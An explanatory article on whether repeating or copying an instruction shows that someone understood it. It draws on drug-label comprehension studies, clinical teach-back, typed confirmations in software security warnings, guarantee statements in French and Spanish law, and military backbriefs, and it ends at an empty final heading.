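For one of the five labels, "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", patients also counted out a day's pills using sweets. The table combines the results for all five labels, as reported in *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021), with the counting results from MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* and Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*.

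| Task | Low literacy | Marginal literacy | Adequate literacy |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| State: one tablet once each day | 86.7% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| State: one tablet in the morning, one at 5 p.m. | 82.7% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| State: two tablets twice daily | 70.7% | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| State: one teaspoonful three times daily | 58.7% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| State: one tablet twice daily for seven days | 52.0% | 66.4% | 73.0% |
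| Count out a day's pills for two tablets twice daily | 34.7% | 63% | 80% |

In the low-literacy group, 70.7% could state the two-tablet instruction but only 34.7% could count out the four pills. The second figure seems to be a percentage of the whole group of 75, although Lin writes that only patients who had stated the instruction correctly had to count. Those patients numbered 53 (70.7% of 75), and no whole number of people out of 53 gives 34.7%, since 18 would be 34.0% and 19 would be 35.8%. But 26 out of 75 is 34.7%.

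So 53 patients stated the instruction correctly and no more than 26 counted correctly. At least 27 of the 53, just over half, therefore passed the spoken check but failed the practical one, whether or not the 22 patients who failed the spoken check also had to count. The spoken check caught those 22 patients but missed at least 27 others.

The gap narrows as reading improves, from 36 percentage points in the low-literacy group to 21 in the marginal group and 9 in the adequate group. But one in five people in the adequate group still didn't count out the right number, so hearing the instruction back may not be enough even with confident readers.

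The researchers acknowledged that weak number skills could explain part of the gap, since counting pills takes a little arithmetic. Wolf doubted that this was the main problem. In Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006), Wolf blames "awkward wording" and says that patients could add two and two. The most common wrong answer was two pills a day, perhaps because "two" followed by "twice" sounds like the same number repeated. Having patients repeat the instruction can miss either problem, because they can say it correctly and still take half the dose.

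Exact repetition would catch some of the other mistakes, because a pharmacist could spot them by comparing the patient's words with the label. Among wrong answers to the teaspoon label, which was for a children's antibiotic, 22% gave the dose as a tablespoon. An American tablespoon holds three teaspoons, so the child would get three times the right amount. Other patients turned "twice daily for seven days" into one tablet a day for seven days.

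Nobody in the study had to repeat anything word for word, although people often cite it as proof that verbatim repetition fails. The researchers asked patients how they would take the medicine, which sounds like a request for an explanation. Patients could look at the label while they answered, and Wolf says that even the weakest readers "could read it back". The markers accepted any answer with the right details, whether the patient read them out or put them in other words. The result therefore counts against both exact repetition and paraphrase that follows the instruction phrase by phrase. "Two pills, two times a day" is roughly in the patient's own words, but the pharmacist still doesn't know how many pills the patient will take in a day.

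The patients weren't taking these medicines, and the researchers didn't observe how they took their own. In an accompanying editorial, Dean Schillinger cited other research in which people who misunderstood the label on their own warfarin, a blood thinner, were more likely to have unsafe blood results. The patients also came from clinics where many people read poorly, so the overall error rates would probably be lower elsewhere.

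*Health Literacy and Prescribing*, an article for family doctors, describes a very similar result from a workshop where patients did repeat the instruction. Many with limited health literacy repeated "take two pills by mouth twice daily" accurately, but they could count out the day's four pills only 37% of the time. Patients with adequate health literacy did so 71% of the time. When the instruction became "take two pills with breakfast and two pills with dinner", the figures rose to 76% and 92%.

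### Rewriting the instruction

The breakfast-and-dinner version leaves the patient one less step to work out. Wolf and colleagues later developed standard instructions on the same principle, which give the number of pills to take in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at bedtime. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, recommends them in *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*.

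Maghroudi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of label wording, and several favour this approach. In a 2009 study of 359 adults, people correctly interpreted 89% of instructions that named a time of day, 61% of those that gave a number of times per day, and 53% of those that gave an interval in hours. Intervals did badly in other studies too. When researchers asked 37 older people how many tablets a day they would take if the label read one every six hours, only about one in five answered four. In a study of 500 patients' own prescriptions, patients misunderstood 55 of the 71 with hourly intervals, but only 4 of the 429 that gave the number of times a day. However, in an older survey of 321 consumers, "every 8 hours" produced more correct answers than "3 times daily".

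Another rewritten label was for painkillers that people take only as needed. It had three lines, headed Take, Wait and Stop, which gave the dose, the gap before the next one and the daily limit. McCarthy and colleagues tested it with 87 adults, who showed when they would take the pills by putting beads into a tray with a slot for each hour of the day. With the standard label, 31.8% went over the limit of six pills, compared with 14.0% with the new one. The new label didn't reduce the share of people who put doses too close together, which was 23.3%, compared with 20.5% with the standard label.

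Rewording medicine labels did not always help people understand them. Wallace and colleagues gave 193 women a bottle of children's medicine marked either "every 12 hours" or "at 7 am and 7 pm", and about 37% described the dosing correctly whichever label they had. A study of 94 people found only a small and uncertain benefit from naming the time of day, although those with limited health literacy did much better with it (91% correct, against 66%). In the largest trial, 845 people with diabetes or high blood pressure received either standard or redesigned labels for medicines they were taking. After nine months, 85.9% of those with the new labels could say how to use their medicines properly, against 77.4% of the others, but they were no better at taking them as prescribed.

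Most of these studies changed several features at once, including the layout and the use of digits, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from naming the times. But the evidence is good enough to justify rewriting the instruction before adding a check, at least when people keep making the same mistake. Naming the times also makes repetition more useful, because a patient who repeats "two in the morning and two in the evening" has said when to take the tablets, which "two tablets twice daily" leaves out. But rewriting can't help with mistakes that the writer didn't foresee, and patients can still repeat a clear sentence without thinking about it.

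### Whether copying words makes understanding worse

All of this concerns repetition's detection effect, meaning whether it reveals an existing misunderstanding. A check may also have a teaching effect, if people know or remember more afterward. *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard* (Mueller and Oppenheimer, 2014) gave educators reason to fear that copying words leaves people knowing or remembering less.

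Mueller and Oppenheimer had students watch recorded talks and take notes on a laptop or by hand. The laptop users wrote more and copied more of the speaker's exact words. In the first experiment, the two groups did about equally well on factual questions, but the laptop users did worse on questions that required them to apply ideas. Students whose notes overlapped more with the talk also tended to score lower. Mueller and Oppenheimer suggested that people can type fast enough to transcribe a talk without thinking about it, while those writing by hand are slower and have to select and rephrase. In a second experiment, they told some laptop users not to copy word for word, but this made little difference to their notes or scores.

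Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the harm. Morehead, Dunlosky and Rawson (2019) found no consistent difference in test scores between students who typed and students who wrote by hand. In one of their experiments, even students who took no notes did about as well. Urry and colleagues (2021) repeated the first experiment with 142 students. The laptop users again copied more of the speaker's words but did no worse on the test, and the pooled results of eight similar studies also showed no disadvantage for laptop users. However, a larger meta-analysis by Flanigan and colleagues (2024) found a small advantage for handwritten notes.

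Even that advantage would be weak evidence about copying, since pens and laptops differ in other ways, such as how many distractions they offer and how easy they make it to draw a diagram. The link between copied words and low scores is only a correlation, and students who are already lost may copy because they can't think of anything else to write. Taking notes through a whole talk is also very different from repeating one sentence. The experiments therefore give pharmacists no good reason to stop asking patients to repeat a dose, although a patient who has repeated it still needs to show how many pills they will take.

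## Making people copy a statement before they commit

Some software and some laws make copying a condition of going ahead. For example, some programs won't delete anything until the user has typed a certain name, and some loan guarantees aren't valid until the guarantor has written a certain statement. This is stricter than asking a patient to repeat a dose, since a patient who refuses can still go home with the tablets.

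### Typing a name before deleting something

Programmers keep their projects on the website GitHub in folders called repositories. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, an owner who wants to delete one must open the "Danger Zone" section of the settings page, then click a button to delete the repository, another to confirm, and a third marked "I have read and understand these effects". They then type the repository's name into a box "to verify that you're deleting the correct repository".

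Requiring people to type a GitHub repository's name before they delete it makes an accidental deletion very unlikely, because people can click three buttons in a row without thinking but rarely type a name by accident. TheServerSide's *How to delete a GitHub repository example*, a guide for developers, gives this reason for the extra steps.

Typing a name to confirm an action can also catch a wrong target. Suppose a programmer means to delete a repository called shop-test but has opened the deletion page for shop-live. If they type "shop-test" from memory, the names won't match and the deletion won't go through. But if they copy the name from the page, it will match and they will delete shop-live. The check therefore works better when the name isn't shown beside the box, although long names are hard to remember.

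Typing a repository's name before deleting it doesn't help an owner who misunderstands what deletion does. On GitHub, deleting a private repository also deletes other users' copies of it, called forks, but an owner who doesn't know this can still type the name correctly. Clicking the button to confirm having read and understood the effects only records the owner's own claim to understand. GitHub can restore some repositories within 90 days, which helps with mistakes that typing the name doesn't prevent.

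Likewise, an approver who has to type out an AI agent's command, such as `python3 setup.py`, learns nothing about what the script will do.

### Making people read one line

Having people type out a line is one of several ways to make them look at it before they act. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) compared typing with other methods in three experiments, using participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks.

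In the first experiment, participants believed they were reviewing online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which appeared to need a Microsoft browser add-on and displayed what looked like a Windows installation window. The window named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and two zeros, for others. 2,277 people reached this window, and each saw one of 12 versions. Nine versions had a feature to draw attention to the publisher's name. Most of these features temporarily blocked the install button, but people could always cancel at once.

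The table shows the share of people who installed the program. The last column includes only those who installed it under the false name and then couldn't pick that name from a list.

| Version | What it did | Genuine name | False name | False name, not identified |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Ordinary | Nothing special | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Request | Opened a second window asking the user to look at the name | 68% | 55% | 46% |
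| Yellow on black | Showed the name in warning-sign colours | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Moving highlight | Spread a yellow highlight from the install button to the name | 70% | 43% | 34% |
| Swipe | Made the user run the mouse across the name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Slow reveal | Hid the name, then faded it in over four seconds | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Highlight and swipe | Combined the two | 67% | 32% | 21% |
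| Highlight and reveal | Combined the two | 64% | 34% | 25% |
| Highlight and wait | Also blocked the install button for five seconds | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Type | Made the user retype the name, with pasting disabled | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the ordinary window, the false name hardly changed what people did. Typing roughly halved the share who installed the falsely named program, but so did the slow reveal and the five-second wait, which took much less effort.

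Typing the name made people more aware of it. All 31 people in that group who installed the falsely named program had just typed "Miicr0s0ft", and 23 of them could identify the name afterwards, while eight could not. With the ordinary window, only 9 of the 53 people who installed the program could identify the name.

The 23 who could identify the false name had installed the program anyway. Some may have noticed the odd spelling without suspecting fraud, while others may have known the risk and accepted it. In the researchers' early trials, people who had spotted the false name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The researchers therefore tested a version of the ordinary window with an added line warning that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. With that line, 43% installed the falsely named program, but the difference from the ordinary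 window could have been due to chance. In the remaining version, which shortened the button text, 48% installed it.

In the second experiment, a game asked 573 people for permission either to store a website cookie (a small, usually harmless file) or to open every file on their computer. With the ordinary window, 51% granted access to all their files. Of the 28 people who had to type out that permission first, only 2 (7%) granted it, and both could say afterwards what they had allowed.

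Typing also cut the share of people who allowed the harmless request, a cookie, from 57% to 23%, so much of its effect may have come from people giving up. A ten-second wait had a similar result, with 19% granting the dangerous permission and 24% the harmless one. A designer who measured only how many people refused the dangerous request would overrate both methods.

### After many repetitions

In those two experiments, each person saw the window only once. The third experiment tested habituation. Participants had five minutes to answer as many nearly identical pop-up windows as they could. Only the "Yes" button worked, and a status line in each window counted the windows they had answered. Partway through, the status line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early", and the "No" button began to work. The researchers counted how many people pressed "No" the first time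 the new line appeared.

Only 14% did so with the ordinary window. Yellow-on-black text had looked promising when people saw it once, but now it did no better, at 15%. The rate was 44% for the highlight combined with swiping, 56% for the highlight with the slow reveal, 58% for swiping alone and 59% for the highlight with a wait. Typing had the highest rate, at 74%.

About a quarter of the typing group typed out an instruction to press "No" and then pressed "Yes". A few may have done this deliberately, since one participant was having fun and wanted to see how many windows they could answer. But most had no obvious reason to stay, and had probably copied the ten-word sentence without taking in its meaning.

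The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of typing. Typing is slow, so people who had to type had answered a median of only 6 windows before the line changed, compared with 54 for people who saw the ordinary window. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues reran the experiment in 2014 with different amounts of exposure, in *Harder to Ignore?*, to separate the effect of the method from that of repetition. With the ordinary window, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third as exposure increased. It didn't fall with typing or swiping, the two methods that made people interact with the text.

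*Replication*, by Busse, Wermke and colleagues, repeated part of the 2014 experiment with the original software. The table shows how many people pressed "No" at the first opportunity in each study.

| Windows seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, repeat | Swipe, repeat |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

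Swiping still worked better than the ordinary window in the repeat, but habituation now seemed to weaken its effect. Busse and colleagues then ran a version in which people earned a small bonus for opening safe messages and lost all of it if they opened an unsafe one. The prospect of losing the bonus reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. In this version, swiping offset nearly all of the harm from seeing 20 earlier windows, so it is still unclear whether swiping resists habituation.

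Busse and colleagues didn't retest typing, partly because participants in the earlier work had found it annoying. Typing was also slow. In the 2013 experiment, people took about 58 seconds to type their first status line and still needed about 16 seconds after practice. The time for swiping dropped from 37 seconds to about 5, and an ordinary window took about one second.

The case for typing as a defence against habituation therefore rests mainly on the 2014 experiment. It also depends on the text changing each time, which designers may overlook. In the 2013 version, at least, the status line included the running count written out in words, so it was slightly different each time and people had to look at it to type it correctly. If a program always asks for the same word, such as "DELETE", users don't have that reason to look and may come to type it as automatically as a password. A typed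 confirmation should therefore include whatever differs from one action to the next.

### Over days and weeks

Five minutes of frantic clicking is not much like ordinary computer use. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

In the first experiment, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days, looking at security warnings and other images while a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images also declined as the warnings repeated. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It declined more slowly when a warning kept changing its appearance, for example by turning red or growing as it opened.

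In the second experiment, 102 students chose and reviewed three apps each weekday for three weeks. They used their own Android phones and an app store that the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They also warned students that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. Students had to pass a short quiz on this rule before they began.

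The students saw fewer than five of these lists a day on average. At the start, they rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end of the three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76%.

Forgetting the rule probably doesn't explain the decline. At the end of the experiment, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the others. They may have stopped reading the lists, or read them and wanted the app anyway. Either way, a comprehension quiz at the start of a long task doesn't ensure that people will still apply the rule weeks later.

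Vance and colleagues didn't test typing, so their results don't show whether a typed confirmation would remain effective over three weeks. The results do suggest that habituation is a problem even at a handful of warnings a day, far fewer than many users of AI agents face.

### Handwritten statements in French and Spanish law

Legislators have used copying to protect people who take on debt. A guarantor promises to pay somebody else's debt if that person doesn't, as when a parent backs a child's loan. French consumer law used to require guarantors to write out a strictly prescribed statement by hand. An ordinance of September 2021 repealed those rules from 1 January 2022 and put a common rule for guarantees into article 2297 of the Civil Code, according to the law firm Hoche Avocats (2022).

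Under the new article (Journal officiel, 2021), individual guarantors must themselves add a statement that they will pay the creditor what the debtor owes if the debtor defaults. The guarantee is void without this statement, which must give a maximum amount. LexisNexis' *Les 10 points clés de la réforme du droit des sûretés* confirms that guarantors no longer have to reproduce a set text, and advises them to give the amount in both words and figures. If the two differ, the amount in words counts.

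According to course material from Panthéon-Sorbonne, a university in Paris, the statement also no longer has to be handwritten. Critics had often complained that the old formalities made guarantees less effective, and the rules had also led to litigation. Requiring exact wording encourages such disputes, because a court may have to decide whether a small copying error matters, even when the guarantor clearly knew what they were promising.

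The reform lets guarantors state the obligation in their own words instead of repeating a set text verbatim. But a bank can still give the guarantor a draft to copy, and the finished document won't show who composed it. Guarantors normally have the right to insist that the creditor sue the debtor first. According to French Business Law's translation of the article, guarantors who give up this right must acknowledge that in their statement, or they keep the right. The creditor therefore has a reason to check that the statement includes this acknowledgement.

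A member of the French parliament asked the government about the need for guarantors to really understand their commitment. The reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, pointed to a different part of the reform, which requires professional creditors to warn individual guarantors. A warning informs guarantors but doesn't show the creditor whether they have understood it.

Spain introduced a handwritten statement in 2013 for certain mortgages, including some that limited how far a variable interest rate could move. Article 6 of Law 1/2013, quoted in the official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2015), required borrowers to write beside their signature that they had been adequately warned of the contract's possible risks. The Bank of Spain set the wording.

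The French and Spanish requirements make people state different things. A French guarantor has to write out the obligation itself, including the amount, and might notice while writing that the amount is larger than they thought. The Spanish article required borrowers to state that they had received a warning, which someone could truthfully write without understanding it. Yet a legal text published by Civil Mercantil describes the handwritten statement as concerning the borrower's real understanding of the risk, which treats a self-report as proof of understanding merely because it is handwritten.

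Spain dropped the requirement six years later. Law 5/2019, which came into force on 16 June 2019, repealed article 6, according to a summary from the finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Ley 5/2019, de 15 de marzo*, 2019). According to the new law's preamble (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2019), information and warnings alone don't make up for the lender's stronger position. The preamble makes notaries, the public officials who authorise mortgage deeds, responsible for advising borrowers impartially and clearing up their doubts about the contract. Notaries must also check that the lender has met the law's deadlines and other transparency requirements. A notary can answer a confused borrower's questions, which a written sentence can't do, but borrowers who wrongly think they have understood may not ask any.

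### The case for copying

Copying slows people down, which helps when they are about to make a slip or need a moment to act on a doubt. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' permissions experiment, however, a ten-second wait put people off harmless requests almost as much as dangerous ones, which is a reason not to rely on delay alone. A pause is more likely to improve a decision if it gives people something worth reading, such as a plain statement of what they stand to lose.

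Copying also marks a decision as serious. Most people seldom write out a formal promise by hand, so a guarantor who has to do it has reason to suspect that this signature matters more than one for a parcel. But this only works if people rarely have to copy things out. A programmer who types a confirmation forty times a day will see nothing special in the next one, even if it deletes the company's customer records.

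A handwritten statement is also better evidence than a ticked box that the signer had the words in front of them, and a lender may need that evidence years later. But the statement can work against a borrower who copied it without understanding, because it suggests that they knew what they were agreeing to. According to the Spanish preamble, the notary's check is meant to produce evidence for both sides, showing that the lender handed over the documents on time and that the borrower had the chance to learn the consequences.

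People may answer more carefully if they know somebody will read their answers. Busse and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón told email users that others could see their responses to security warnings. This approach, combined with warnings tailored to the situation, resisted habituation. Busse and colleagues consider it unrealistic for much everyday internet use, because somebody has to read the responses. It is more practical for rare, high-stakes actions, which an organisation would probably want a second person to review anyway.

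## Running a teach-back, step by step

In a teach-back, the clinician responds to the patient's explanation, and the two continue until the patient gets it right. A guarantor who copies out a statement gets no such response, even if they have misunderstood it. AHRQ sets out the teach-back procedure in a toolkit for doctors' practices.

### The steps

The clinician starts by choosing the few points that the patient must know to be safe. One of AHRQ's sample questions is about the three most important things to know about diabetes. Coleman's draft policy for hospital discharge also has three points: the patient's main problem, what to do about it, and why that matters. For a new medicine, AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide for teams of health workers, suggests covering the dose, when to take it and how to respond to side effects. The clinician can then compare the patient's answer with the chosen points,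 and is more likely to notice when a patient who talks confidently about two of them leaves out the third.

The clinician then explains one small part and asks the patient to explain it back before going on to the next. AHRQ calls this "Chunk and Check". Waiting until the end of the visit gives the patient more to remember, and an early misunderstanding may have led them to misunderstand everything that came after it. For *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, Egenberg, Lie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced teachers of clinical communication. One said that explaining should be "much more frisbee than shot put", meaning that the clinician gives a little information and uses the patient's reply to decide what to say next. The teachers also advised first finding out what the patient already knows and dealing with any strong emotion, because upset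 people find it hard to take things in.

When asking for the explanation, the clinician takes responsibility for any confusion, usually with a phrase like "I want to make sure I explained that clearly." This spares the patient some embarrassment, and the explanation is often at fault. AHRQ lets patients look at a leaflet while they answer, but not simply read it out, because a teach-back checks understanding, not memory.

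If something is wrong or missing, AHRQ tells the clinician to explain it differently and ask again. Repeating the same sentence more slowly may only help the patient memorise it. In Healthy North Coast's *Teach back Checklist* (2020), an Australian adaptation of AHRQ's material, the patient then teaches back the whole message, not just the corrected part. This is sensible because a patient can repeat a correction without seeing how it changes the rest.

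AHRQ and AAFP, the American family doctors' association, both tell clinicians to keep going until the patient's account is accurate. This may not be possible with someone who is exhausted or has dementia. Coleman's draft policy allows for this by having staff record what the patient has shown they understand and, if that isn't enough to be safe, a plan for following up. The plan might be a phone call the next day, or a second explanation with the patient's daughter in the room. Recording what the patient got wrong at first also helps, so the next nurse knows what to ask about.

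### Good and bad wordings

Small differences in the question can change what the clinician learns.

| What the clinician asks | What is likely to happen |
| :--- | :--- |
| "Do you understand?" | The patient says yes. |
| "Do you have any questions?" | The patient says no, perhaps because they don't know what they have missed. |
| "Can you tell me again what I just told you?" | The patient feels tested and repeats the clinician's words. |
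| "Could you go over everything we discussed?" | The patient mentions whatever they remember best. |
| "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" | The patient has to explain the plan in everyday words to someone who wasn't there. |
| "I want to be sure I explained this properly. Which tablets will you take tomorrow morning?" | The patient gives a definite answer, which the clinician can check. |

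The question about the partner comes from AHRQ. It sounds natural, but the patient can answer it without mentioning the dose, so the clinician may need to follow up with a more specific question.

### A new tablet mistaken for a replacement

Suppose a woman takes one amlodipine tablet every morning for high blood pressure. Her blood pressure is still too high, so her doctor adds a second drug. "I'm starting you on losartan," the doctor says. "It's one tablet every morning." Then the doctor says, "I want to make sure I explained that properly. When you get up tomorrow, which tablets will you take?" The woman answers, "Just the losartan. The other one wasn't working."

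"I can see why you'd think that," says the doctor. "I told you about the new tablet but not what to do with the old one." The doctor puts the two boxes side by side on the desk. "The amlodipine is helping, but not enough. The losartan works in a different way, so you need both. Let me see if I've been clearer this time. How will you explain the change to your husband?" She says, "I'm keeping my old tablet and adding a new one, so I'll take one of each every morning."

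The doctor asks the patient what she will do when the amlodipine runs out. "I was going to leave it at that," she says, "but I suppose I need to get some more." The doctor agrees and tells her to keep taking both drugs unless someone at the practice tells her to stop. The patient then explains the whole plan again, including the repeat prescriptions. The doctor writes in the notes that the patient at first thought losartan replaced amlodipine, and that she can now explain that she needs both drugs and will renew both.

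Nothing in the doctor's first explanation was false, and the woman could have repeated it word for word. AAFP's sample question, "how will you take your new medicine?", would probably not have revealed the mistake, because she would have answered, correctly, that she takes one tablet every morning. The doctor found it by asking about all her tablets. She also gave her reason, that the old drug wasn't working, so the doctor knew what to explain.

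### Asking for a demonstration

When an instruction is easier to show than to describe, the clinician can ask for a show-back, in which the patient demonstrates what they will do. AHRQ calls this the "show-me" method. Coleman's example is "Show me how you use this inhaler." AHRQ also recommends show-back whenever a clinician prescribes a new medicine or changes a dose, because patients make mistakes like those with the two-tablet label in the study by Davis, Wolf and colleagues. AHRQ's sample wording for a blood thinner starts with the remark that many people have trouble with this drug, so that the patient won't feel singled out.

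In a show-back, a patient who copies each movement right after a nurse demonstrates an inhaler may only be imitating, just as a patient can repeat words without understanding them. It is better to wait a few minutes, then hand over the inhaler without prompting. The patient should also use the equipment they will have at home, such as their own pill box or the measuring spoon that came with the medicine.

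Someone can demonstrate a technique perfectly without knowing when to use it. Many people with asthma have one inhaler for daily use and another for attacks. They could use both correctly in the clinic and still reach for the wrong one when they can't breathe. AHRQ's guide for teams therefore recommends that the patient or a relative describe the process step by step and then demonstrate it before going home.

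### Where teach-back came from

Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), used the word "teachback" in the 1970s. In his research on learning, students studied a topic, then taught it back to the experimenter, explaining how things worked and why. It isn't clear whether clinicians took the word from Pask or arrived at it independently.

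In *Closing the loop* (2003), an early and influential medical study at a public hospital in San Francisco, Dean Schillinger and colleagues analysed recordings of visits between 38 doctors and 74 patients with diabetes and limited health literacy. They looked for any time a doctor tried to find out whether the patient remembered or understood something new. Doctors did this in 12 of 61 visits (20%) and for 15 of 124 new concepts (12%).

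Schillinger's 2010 talk, *Literacy, Health Communication and Diabetes Disparities*, reported that patients answered wrongly about half the time when a doctor did ask. The doctors checked only 15 concepts, so that is seven or eight mistakes, but it gives some idea of what they might have found if they had asked about the other 109.

The study became well known for another finding, that patients whose doctors had checked were more likely to have good control of their blood sugar. Good control meant a score no higher than the group's average of 8.6% on a test that reflects blood sugar over the previous two or three months. After adjustment for other differences, these patients' odds of good control were about 15 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 to 111, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

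The study also can't show that checking caused the difference. Doctors who check may be better at other parts of their job, or may find it easier to check with patients who are already managing well. "It's not an experiment," Schillinger told the audience in 2010. The study didn't look at teach-back alone, either. UCSF's *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003), the university's announcement of the results, explains that some doctors asked patients to restate instructions, while others asked them to respond to new information. Later trials provide stronger evidence on whether teach-back works.

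Schillinger and colleagues found that visits with a check took no longer than visits without one. Coleman says a teach-back takes about a minute. AHRQ quotes a children's practice where a trainee doctor's visits became shorter with practice, though this was one doctor's own project. Part of the time saved may come from better explanations. Darren DeWalt, one of the toolkit's writers, told American Medical News (2012) that doctors explain things better the first time if they know they will have to check.

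### How teach-backs go wrong

Clinicians often don't ask for a teach-back. Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues (2019), in *Perception Versus Reality*, recorded 80 visits with 16 trainee doctors near Atlanta. The doctors rated teach-back as important, and their questionnaire answers suggested that they used it in about 60% of visits, but the recordings contained only two teach-backs. The 60% figure is rough because the only answer choices were "never", "some", "many" and "all".

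In one of those two, the doctor asked, "Can you tell me again what I just told you?" Feinberg and colleagues criticised both doctors for testing the patient and taking little responsibility for the explanation. After an hour's training, which included examples of what to say, ten of the 16 doctors used teach-back, 41 times in 78 visits. They also used friendlier wording, such as "can you basically tell me what the plan is?" The doctors knew they were being recorded and the study had no comparison group, so the increase may overstate how often they would use teach-back when nobody was listening.

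The friendlier questions were also broader. One doctor asked the patient to "reiterate everything we talked about", whereas a doctor before the training had asked specific follow-up questions about how to take a headache drug. Feinberg and colleagues report that, after the training, all but two patients answered correctly, and those two said only "I'm good" and "Everything is good". So the doctors apparently found no mistakes, although fewer than half of the patients had adequate health literacy. Perhaps these patients had simpler instructions than Schillinger's patients, but a question as broad as "what's the plan?" also makes it easy to answer without making a mistake.

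The patients who said "I'm good" had been asked to explain what they'd been told, but they answered as if the question were "Do you understand?" A doctor who accepts that answer hasn't finished the teach-back. Neither has a doctor who corrects a mistake and moves on without asking again, because the patient may not have understood the correction either.

Parroting is harder to spot, because the answer is accurate. One sign is that the patient uses the clinician's phrases, especially technical ones they wouldn't normally use. The clinician can then ask about a particular situation, as the doctor did with the amlodipine running out.

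Clinicians who have trained in teach-back can still find it hard to use. Mälstam, Ytterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, followed staff in Stockholm who had trained in teach-back to prepare stroke patients for going home. They interviewed 18 clinicians and four managers, and observed 11 meetings with patients. In one meeting, the clinician hesitated, looked at some notes, then asked if the patient had any questions instead of asking for a summary. Both seemed unsure whether the conversation was over. Another clinician described searching for the right words and not finding them.

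Some clinicians described "cold showers", moments when they realized they had handled a teach-back badly. These moments made some want more practice and discouraged others. Many wanted a colleague to watch and discuss the teach-back afterwards, but this seldom happened, and some felt they were the only ones on the ward still using the method.

They also ran out of time. One clinician, sometimes responsible for 22 patients alone, said teach-back was impossible on those days. A manager thought it took longer but gave patients much more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American reports that visits with teach-back took no longer, since these clinicians were still learning and their wards were short of staff. Correcting a misunderstanding also takes time, so a clinician in a hurry has a reason not to look for one. The researcher who interviewed the staff had also helped to train them,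 so they may have kept further complaints to themselves.

A manager who wants to know whether staff use teach-back properly therefore has to watch or listen. AHRQ recommends a designated observer. Healthy North Coast's checklist includes whether the health worker spoke slowly enough, took responsibility for the explanation, asked the patient to explain in their own words and, after a mistake, explained again and rechecked. AHRQ also suggests that staff rate their own conviction and confidence before they start, and again after one and three months. But good ratings can be misleading, as they were for the trainee doctors near Atlanta.

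### Briefing orders back in the army

Military commanders have a similar problem, because they give orders to people who will carry them out later and out of sight. The US Army uses two checks. Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief as soon as they receive an order, stating what the commander wants to achieve, what their own unit must do and why, and how its mission fits with those of other units. After they have had time to plan, they give a backbrief, explaining how they will carry out their mission.

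A confirmation brief is much like a teach-back, and it also lets commanders find gaps in their own plans, according to Marine Corps University's *Brief Purpose*. A backbrief also checks the leader's plan, because a leader who can restate a task may still have a plan that won't accomplish it.

*Backbriefs*, an appendix to an Army field manual, warns that talking through a plan in a backbrief reveals fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal, and recommends doing both. *Types of Rehearsals*, an Army guide, criticises the 38% of task forces at the combat training centres that used backbriefs as their only rehearsal.

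Shattuck and Woods describe a test of how well subordinates understood their commander's intent in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*. A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose that should guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. According to the account in Military Review (2000), four battalion commanders wrote orders for a simulated defence. Each had four company commanders, who spent a week writing their own orders and then briefed them back.

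The company commanders then received two invented reports from the battlefield. In the first, they could no longer complete their own task but could still help achieve the battalion commander's aim. In the second, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had already said what they would expect in each case.

The battalion commanders judged that the decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases (53%). But in three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and made the expected decision by accident. In three more, the decision was substantially different, and the battalion commander had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six matches, the decisions matched in 11 of the 32 cases (34%). Officers who had worked together for longer did no better.

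All 16 company commanders had briefed their orders back, so we can't tell from the study how they would have done without doing so. Some of the unexpected decisions may also have been reasonable. Still, a backbrief that satisfied the battalion commander was a poor predictor of what the subordinate would do once the plan broke down. Some company commanders stuck to their assigned task even when events elsewhere put the larger aim at risk. Others understood a military term such as "delay" differently from their commander, which a backbrief can easily hide if both officers use the same word.

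*Military Review* recommends turning the test into a training exercise. The battalion's second-in-command writes three to five situations in which the plan has failed, or has succeeded unexpectedly, but the commander's intent still applies. The commander and each subordinate separately reason aloud on video about what the subordinate should do, then watch the recordings together. They compare their reasons as well as their decisions, which shows whether a subordinate reached the right answer by accident.

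## What trials show about teach-back

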